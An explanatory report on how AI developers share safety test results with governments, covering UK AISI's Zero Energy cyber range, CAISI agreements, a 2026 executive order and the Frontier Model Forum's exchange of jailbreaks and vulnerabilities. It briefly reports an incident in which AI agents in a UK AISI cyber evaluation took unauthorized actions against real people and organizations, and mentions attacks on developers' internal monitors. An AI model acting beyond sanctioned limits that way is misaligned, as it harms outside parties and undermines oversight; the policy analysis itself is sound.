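# Sharing safety-critical AI test information between developers and governments

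## What developers and governments share, and through which channels

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models among the most capable in the world, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 they have given a few governments early access to their models, along with their own test results, descriptions of how they prevent misuse and, increasingly, accounts of what has gone wrong. They share most of this under voluntary agreements, but the European Union and some American states now require parts of it by law.

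### Evaluations before release

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests how useful models are for cyber, chemical and biological attacks, how well they can act on their own and how strong their safeguards are. Some evaluations are simple exams in which a program scores a model's answers to hundreds of questions. Hacking requires a more realistic test, so UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services that a model has to attack from start to finish without help.

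One such range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), UK AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defense, helped review its security design. Unlike an earlier range, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find. It also has defenses that a careful company would use, such as signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. The model starts on a computer connected to the network, with no login for the company's systems. It succeeds if it obtains the password hash of the research division's main administrator account. A password hash is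 a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can often use in place of the real one.

In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. An infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

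The conditions of such a test matter as much as the score. UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result describes their underlying capability, not what an ordinary customer could get out of them. No security team was watching the simulated network, and one of the main Windows protections for stored credentials was off because it worked badly with the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into other systems to reach. The test therefore measured what a model can do once it is inside a network, but not whether it could have got in. The models might have done better with a larger computing budget, better software around them or a human to steer them, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quoted UK AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter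 Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, but still told British organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

A government wants results of this kind before release, when it and the developer can do more with them. While only a small group has access to a model, its developer can strengthen the safeguards, restrict who gets the model or delay the launch, and the government can warn the people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) credits UK AISI with helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities at this stage. After release, they have fewer options. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough hardware can use to run the model),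 nobody can recall the copies.

Developers also test their own models, but they profit from releasing them and lack a government's classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hacking groups. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing center in the US Commerce Department, has therefore included classified testing in its agreements with developers. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes these arrangements.

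### What changes hands

Evaluators most need access to the model itself. Access may begin weeks before a launch or continue after it, and developers frequently give CAISI a reduced-safeguard version, which has some or all of the safeguards removed. Without such a version, an evaluator who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the dangerous skill or just declined to use it. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

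Developers also share results from their own tests. They publish some of these in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Governments may learn more, and sooner, because a company can brief an agency on a new capability or on preliminary findings from red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm.

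Descriptions of safeguards help evaluators choose their attacks, because a filter that reads each request has to be attacked differently from a monitor that watches an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) over hours of work. In July 2026 UK AISI described early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier developers run inside their own companies, which an outsider could hardly have tested from a public website.

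Vulnerabilities are flaws that someone could exploit. They include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. Much of this information goes from governments to companies, because government evaluators often find the flaws. Threat intelligence covers who is trying to steal or manipulate a model, what methods they use and what traces they leave. A developer sees attempts on its own service, while an intelligence agency may know about the same group's other activities.

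Finally, incidents are harmful or dangerous events that have already happened. Unlike with everything above, a law may require the developer to disclose them, which is why the industry has asked for separate channels.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, covers three activities that people tend to treat as one. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge, without a triggering event. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred. Incident response is containing such an event and recovering from it.

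| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all parties | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
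| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's internal teams and affected parties |

Hacking also illustrates the difference between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. If a developer finds in its own laboratory that a new model can cross a well-defended network, nothing has happened to anyone yet, and briefing UK AISI or CAISI on the finding is information sharing. If the model then escapes the simulation during a test and enters a real company's servers, the developer must report the event to the authority if it meets a law's definition of an incident. The developer also has to respond to the incident, without waiting for the report, by cutting off the model's access, tracing what it touched and helping the company clean up.

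The Forum argues that sharing, reporting and response each suffer when lawmakers or companies confuse them with one another. Sharing depends on trust, because a company will say less if it fears a penalty, a lawsuit or helping its competitors. The Forum therefore expects companies to limit what they contribute to a sharing forum if a contribution could by itself trigger a duty to report. Reporting depends on a precise definition of what must be reported. The authority has to search for serious cases among many trivial ones if the definition covers every anomaly and false alarm, while a vague definition leads companies to interpret it differently, so nobody can compare their reports. A short deadline that presupposes a finished analysis of causes will also produce early and unreliable accounts. A duty to report does not create the staff and procedures to act on reports, so the Forum wants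 authorities to develop reporting requirements and the capacity to respond together.

This argument comes from companies that would have to do the reporting, and narrow definitions and protected channels suit them. The Forum appeals to experience in aviation and nuclear energy but cites no case in which the confusion has harmed AI safety. Its reasoning about incentives is still plausible. The drawback is that it would leave near misses mainly to voluntary sharing, so an authority would learn of a near miss only if the company chose to share it. In practice, the boundaries are also less clear than the table suggests. Companies can report incidents voluntarily, as the Forum acknowledges, and a testing body can have an incident of its own. UK AISI published an incident report in 2026 after AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

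The Frontier Model Forum runs a channel for sharing information among its members. It told a NIST workshop that same May that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Those reports go to public authorities, whose powers differ considerably.

### The receiving bodies

UK AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, and works with developers by consent.

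CAISI also dates from 2023, when the Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change of name to CAISI on 3 June 2025 (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Through both changes it has tested models by agreement. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents American interests against foreign regulation that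 Washington considers burdensome, so a foreign developer deals with an evaluator that has a stake in the competition.

Congress did not create the center, and in May 2026 it still lacked permanent legal standing (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would give a regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Classified work involves other agencies. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models, which the government asks participating developers to submit for voluntary early review (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

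The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026.

California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that don't. New York enacted a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Neither state has a testing body on the scale of UK AISI, so hands-on testing before release still depends mostly on the developer's consent, and the legal duties mainly cover documents and incident notices.

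### Timeline

- July 2023: voluntary commitments by leading AI companies at the White House.
- November 2023: AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England; British and American AI safety institutes announced.
- April 2024: British–American partnership on joint testing.
- May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- August 2024: first US testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.
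- November and December 2024: joint British–American tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.
- February 2025: new name for UK AISI.
- March 2025: information-sharing agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members.
- June 2025: US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- August 2025: first AI Act duties for providers of general-purpose models.
- January 2026: California's frontier AI law in force.
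- 5 May 2026: CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: US executive order on covered frontier models.
- 3 August 2026: White House announcement of a finalized voluntary testing framework, the subject of Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
- August 2026: start of the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models.
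- 29 September 2026: White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- By November 2026: CAISI becomes CAISSI.
- 1 December 2026: UK AISI's Zero Energy results.
- 3 December 2026: first implementation dates under the White House accord, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

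## Agreeing the terms of voluntary testing

Where no law obliges a developer to hand over a model, the developer and the public body have to agree the conditions. They must decide which models the agreement covers, when access starts and how long it lasts, and which version the developer supplies. They also need rules on who in government may see the results, what the evaluators may use the model for, what anyone may publish, and what happens if the results are bad.

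### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The parties would also do joint research on evaluating models and reducing their risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company that withheld a model would have risked embarrassment but no penalty.

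The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them. NIST disclosed this on 5 May 2026, when it announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The renegotiated terms reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but NIST did not say which clauses had changed. In its 2024 notice, NIST emphasised safety research and placed the agreements under President Biden's AI policy. In its 2026 notice, it emphasised national security and said one purpose was to give government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Only the 2026 notice mentions testing in classified settings, testing versions with reduced safeguards, and using evaluators from other agencies, although the 2024 agreements may have allowed these too.

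NIST also stressed that the 2026 agreements are flexible enough to keep up with changes in AI. With flexible wording, the two sides don't have to renegotiate whenever a new kind of test appears, but the developer knows less about what CAISI will ask for next year.

The terms of UK AISI's voluntary testing are harder to describe than the testing itself. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart, as SC Media reported. UK AISI's later Zero Energy report suggests that OpenAI accepted two further conditions, that the institute could test with the cyber safeguards off and that it could publish the results under the models' names.

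### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the cyber defense of government systems, but section 3 covers testing. In that section, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce a benchmarking process and a voluntary framework, in consultation with other officials.

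A classified benchmarking process measures how capable models are at hacking and other cyber tasks, and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides whether a model has reached the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". A model's chemical and biological capabilities, which CAISI also tests for, do not affect whether it is covered.

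Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Developers can also help the government choose "trusted partners", organizations that receive the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

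The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. Public release can come later, because the order does not limit how long the trusted partners may have the model to themselves. A developer may therefore have to wait once before releasing the model to trusted partners and again before releasing it to the public. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the government's window.

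The order states that section 3 gives no authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. A commentary in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. The exclusion does not affect powers that agencies already hold under other laws. The order also gives developers no enforceable rights, so if officials leaked a model or kept it for 40 days, its developer would need a separate binding contract to sue.

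The White House explains why it chose a voluntary design in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It argues that new cyber and national security risks require the government and companies to act together. It adds that the private sector leads in AI and that government should work with innovators and not stifle them, in contrast to what it calls the Biden administration's "top-down" approach. The fact sheet gives no reason for classifying the benchmarks. One likely reason is that a published hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to score below the threshold.

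Trump had been due to sign an earlier version in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited leading AI executives before Trump called off the signing. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), which also mentions reports that several prominent technology executives had objected.

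The dispute seems to have been mainly about time. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days for its review and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order allows 30 and adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the framework's drafters must consult. Pompilio reports in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) that the signed text is otherwise nearly identical to the draft Politico published on 22 May. If these accounts are right, the objections shortened the review by two months but changed little else in the scheme.

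### The framework that the White House kept private

Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* calculates that the 60 days ended on 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that an unnamed White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the finished version with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia.

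The administration has not published the framework. The order does not require publication, and three unnamed sources told Axios that the administration had no plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The only reason on record comes from the unnamed official, who told Axios that the White House was not going to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. The official was claiming discretion over publication and did not identify any harm it would cause. The framework was still private in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

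Outsiders therefore know the contents through people who spoke anonymously, mainly to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*. They say the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. Officials from several offices carry out the review, and the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

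Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not make clear whose employees. If the phrase means government staff, the rule protects the developer's secrets. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) says it apparently means the developer's own staff. In that case, a company might have to stop using its newest model internally for a month, a much heavier demand than anything in the published order.

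Excluding open models seems inconsistent with the purpose of testing before release. Nobody can recall published weights, so an early test is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. Nolan points out that the exclusion also seems to cover the Chinese open models that most worry US officials, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies would be unlikely to submit models to the NSA anyway. The exclusion gives American developers of open models fewer obstacles and perhaps a chance to catch up.

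Axios' sources expected many developers of less advanced systems to be left out of the framework, and Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were at the briefing. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source companies fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and that companies working with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model.

How serious this is depends on whether customers come to treat a review as a mark of quality. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor a developer has to disclose that a review took place. There is therefore no official list of approved models, but a developer can still advertise its participation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

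Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" in private, and feared that it would be more burdensome than Biden's policy. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public. Publishing the framework would partly address both complaints, but Thierer would still object to a heavy burden, and Trahan would still object to the NSA's role.

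### A checklist of terms

The table shows what each arrangement provides. The information in the last column comes from anonymous accounts, except for the fact that the White House has not published the framework.

| Term | US agreements of 2024 and 2026, from NIST's notices | Executive order of 2 June 2026 | August 2026 framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models count | "Major new models" (2024); frontier models (2026) | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks |
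| Timing | Before and after release; no number of days given | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | 30-day review before release |
| Version | Frequently one with reduced or no safeguards (2026) | Not specified | As close to public release as possible |
| Who has access | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies (2026) | The federal government, under confidentiality and insider-risk rules | Officials from several offices, with access logs |
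| Permitted uses | Testing, research and feedback; understanding international competition (2026) | Left to the framework | Unknown |
| Publication | Not mentioned | Assessments to developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Framework unpublished; rules on results unknown |
| After a bad result | Feedback (2024); voluntary improvements (2026) | No consequence named; no licensing authorized | Unknown |

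A developer planning a release wants to know early whether the testing terms will cover its model. One option is a threshold for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the earlier federal threshold as 10²⁶ operations and the EU's as 10²⁵. A developer can work out its model's figure before training begins. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because more efficient methods produce the same capability with fewer operations, and further training that uses little compute can add new skills without crossing the threshold. A capability test measures danger more directly, but it can't be run until there is a model to test, and a developer can't predict the result if the test is secret.

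De Mooy proposes a public threshold that triggers review, followed by classified tests. She cites American export rules, under which the government published limits, such as the length of encryption keys, but kept its assessment methods secret. This looks better than a wholly classified threshold. The order lets developers ask about a particular model rather than guess, but they cannot check whether a competitor with a similar model got the same answer.

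An agreement needs to specify more about timing than a maximum. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could give the government two days' access and still comply. De Mooy notes that the order also leaves open when the clock starts, what would justify an extension and what happens when time runs out. She wants release to follow automatically at the end of the period unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. That would protect developers from an indefinite delay. Evaluators would need something in return, such as a guaranteed minimum period that starts only once they have working access, so that a slow handover doesn't use up their time.

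The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers a less formal arrangement in which developers give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law, and the institute fears that a later administration will use any formal checkpoint as a political weapon. The proposal is close to what CAISI's agreements already provide, so developers could still refuse to take part.

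Testing nearly finished models, as is reportedly preferred, gives results that apply to what customers will use, whereas an early version may gain or lose abilities in later training. But late testing leaves less time to repair serious flaws and misses the months when the developer's own staff may already be using the model. The order lets a developer consult the government while a model is still in development, so the parties could agree on an early discussion followed by a test of the near-final model. They should also specify whether evaluators get a reduced-safeguard version, the ordinary one or both, since only the ordinary version shows how well the safeguards work.

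Wider access within government brings in more expertise. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose national security experts from several agencies regularly give feedback on its evaluations. But each additional office increases the risk of a leak, and a developer may have reason to distrust a particular one. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February 2026 and has sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The NSA is part of that department, so the NSA director, who decides whether Anthropic's models are covered, works for the company's opponent in court. A clause naming the offices allowed to see the model and the results would help, and the reported access logs would let someone check whether officials had complied.

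The parties must also agree on what the evaluators may do with the model. An agency that receives a powerful hacking model for testing could use it to find weaknesses in government networks, or in those of a foreign state. The order mentions rules on "use" but leaves their content to the unpublished framework. Developers may welcome defensive uses, since the order also provides for sharing covered models with hospitals, banks and utilities, but some will not want a test copy used in an intelligence operation. The terms should also cover the test environment. In the UK AISI incident of 2026, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards, and Nolan reports that two models took 19 unauthorized actions. An agreement can specify in advance who approves such conditions and who monitors the test.

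Organizations outside government also want access. De Mooy estimated in August 2026 that roughly 100 organizations had early access to frontier models, without published criteria for selecting them. Early access is valuable both to companies that defend networks and to those that only want an advantage over competitors. Without published criteria, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked the right contacts.

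The case for secrecy is strongest for reports that would teach someone how to carry out an attack or reveal a developer's trade secrets, and much weaker for the rules of the process. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group that has asked the White House to release the framework, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. De Mooy suggests keeping technical findings classified while publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures would reveal little about any one model, unless so few developers took part that readers could guess which model was which.

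### What happens after a bad result

The agreements provide for feedback and voluntary improvements, but neither they nor the order specifies what will happen if a developer and the government disagree about how dangerous a model is. Two events in June 2026 showed how such a disagreement might go.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In practice the whole public lost access, for nineteen days by De Mooy's count. The legal basis is open to doubt, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog says the export regulations may be a "strained fit" for the case.

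Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes OpenAI as acting under pressure from the administration.

An article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, concludes that the government now runs a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Adam Conner, who wrote it and the October list of open questions, argues that developers who have seen what happened to Anthropic will treat a request as an order, though he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The sequence of events fits his argument but does not prove it. OpenAI might have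 agreed in order to stay on good terms with an important customer, or because it shared some of the concern. The episode does show that the government can delay a public launch without using formal power.

De Mooy would replace such requests with a fixed list of outcomes: the government could let the release proceed, attach conditions, limit who gets the model, impose a fixed-length delay or restrict the model under a named law. It would give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. This would be fairer to developers and easier for Congress to supervise, but a formal decision that a release may "proceed" looks much like the preclearance that the order disclaims. An administration that wants to avoid the appearance of licensing therefore has a reason to keep its requests informal, which leaves the developer without a formal decision to appeal.

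CAISI could not fully solve this problem in its own agreements, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also imposed the export controls on Anthropic. No government could sensibly promise not to use voluntary test results to restrict a model it believed to be dangerous. A developer can more realistically ask for advance notice of any restriction, a chance to fix the flaw first and a written statement of the legal power involved.

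## Protecting trade secrets and hazardous information

A developer that submits an unreleased model for testing risks exposing some of its most valuable property, and the evaluators risk exposing their tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The model's owner has a set of information it wants to keep private (P_M) and a set it needs from the evaluator (R_M). The evaluator has a set it wants to keep private (P_E) and a set it needs from the owner (R_E). A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M, so that each side needs something the other wants to withhold.

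### What each side could lose

Developers worry most about a model's weights, since anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Details of its architecture and training would help competitors build something similar. Details of its safeguards would help competitors as well as attackers who want to get around those safeguards. Training data is sensitive because it is expensive to collect and may contain personal information. Bucknall and colleagues add that a company may keep it secret to defend itself against copyright claims.

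Evaluators mainly want to protect their questions. If a developer records the questions and they end up in training data, the developer's next model may score well because it has seen the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Evaluators may also want to hide their methods so that developers can't game the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that recognized the official emissions test and changed how the engine behaved. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when someone is testing its model.

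Some test findings are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause serious harm if it spread, whoever owns it. Examples include a working jailbreak and a record of where a model gave useful advice on making a pathogen. If such a finding leaks, the victims may be people who had no part in the agreement between developer and government, and a contract that compensates the developer for the leak would not help them.

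Most outside evaluators query the model through the developer's own servers, which protects the weights but lets the developer see every question. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep any data, but an evaluator has no good way to check. The ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore uses a "semi-private" set of questions for commercial models and holds back a fully private set. Developers also have a legitimate reason to monitor testing, because they need to know that evaluators are staying within the agreed limits. As long as testing is voluntary, they can refuse terms that prevent this.

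### Confidentiality law

Nondisclosure agreements are the usual protection, and the June 2026 executive order calls for nondisclosure rules in the federal framework. Such terms work best against deliberate leaks that someone can trace, and less well against accidents, such as when a developer's logging system saves a test set and another team trains on it a year later.

A government that receives information may also have to publish it. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records. The act exempts classified information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and material that another law tells agencies to withhold. But the agency has to decide whether an exemption covers each record, and the requester can challenge that decision in court. An unclassified description of how a model might help an attacker is harder to fit into these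 exemptions than a company's trade secrets are. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, asked Congress for clearer guidance on when agencies might have to disclose sensitive information that companies had given them voluntarily.

In the European Union, developers have less choice about what to hand over. Breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the data they strictly need. Margoni and King (2026) describe Article 53 as a tiered system, in which the authorities can obtain technical documentation that the public never sees.

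Developers and officials can still disagree about what is necessary. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites a 2024 ruling in a competition case, in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court required disclosure of trade secrets to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate" and weighed the investigators' needs against the company's interest in secrecy. If courts treat AI Act requests the same way, a developer could contest requests for individual documents and slow an investigation, even if it eventually had to produce them.

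California's frontier AI law exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public-records act, so journalists and competitors can't get them through a records request. An office that receives these reports also needs secure systems and a short list of people with access, because the exemption doesn't protect the reports from hackers or careless officials.

Classified facilities, which CAISI's 2026 agreements allow for, offer stronger protection, but the developer's engineers may lack the security clearance to read the results. Evaluators may then be able to tell the engineers only that a model is dangerous in some area, without sharing the questions and answers the engineers would need to fix it.

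### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's members found a narrower solution for sharing among themselves. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about frontier AI risks. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year settling the agreement's scope and legal protections.

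The agreement covers only three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning.
- Threats, meaning attempts to get into or manipulate a model, along with the people and methods behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as skill at developing weapons, at hacking or at acting autonomously.

It also limits members to nine uses of what they receive, which the Frontier Model Forum published in its May 2026 brief: detecting threats, developing models more safely, planning for incidents, designing evaluations, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing safety guidance, monitoring for misuse and finding weaknesses in their own systems. For example, a company that receives a collection of jailbreaks may use it to generate training data that closes a known safety gap in its own model, but may not use it to make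 the model more competitive in other ways.

This restriction is easier to follow for some kinds of information than for others. A jailbreak is useful mainly for attacking a model or defending it. But if one company explains how its model became good at long hacking tasks, engineers at another company learn something about building such a model and cannot forget it when they return to product work. The Forum has not publicly explained how members check that recipients keep to the nine uses. Companies therefore have a reason to be more open about flaws than about capabilities.

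The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update, says members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says the Forum also used the agreement to develop resources for handling dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum added that the exchanges led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

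These results are self-reported, and the agreement is not public. The Forum has not said how many items members exchanged, which company contributed what, or which flaws they fixed as a result. The claim that the exchange works at some level is credible, since six competitors signed the agreement and the Forum names specific kinds of material. Outsiders cannot tell whether members share their most serious problems or mainly those they can reveal with little harm to themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no further progress update as of 10 September 2026.

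Governments were not part of the exchange. The Forum's 2023 mandate includes sharing with them, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how to do so. Its members already dealt with CAISI and other agencies separately, and Meserole urged Congress to build on existing channels instead of creating new ones. Adding an agency to the Forum's agreement would also raise a question that doesn't arise among companies, which is whether the agency could use what it learned to fine a member or restrict its model. The nine uses the agreement permits do not include law enforcement. An agency with enforcement powers would have to accept that limit, negotiate an exception or send only staff who do no enforcement work.

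### Antitrust law

The Forum had to keep its scope narrow partly because its members compete. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and a joint decision to delay risky models could look like an agreement to limit output. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, employees of some leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason they don't cooperate more. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that on 23 February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance. Meanwhile, a company can ask them for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

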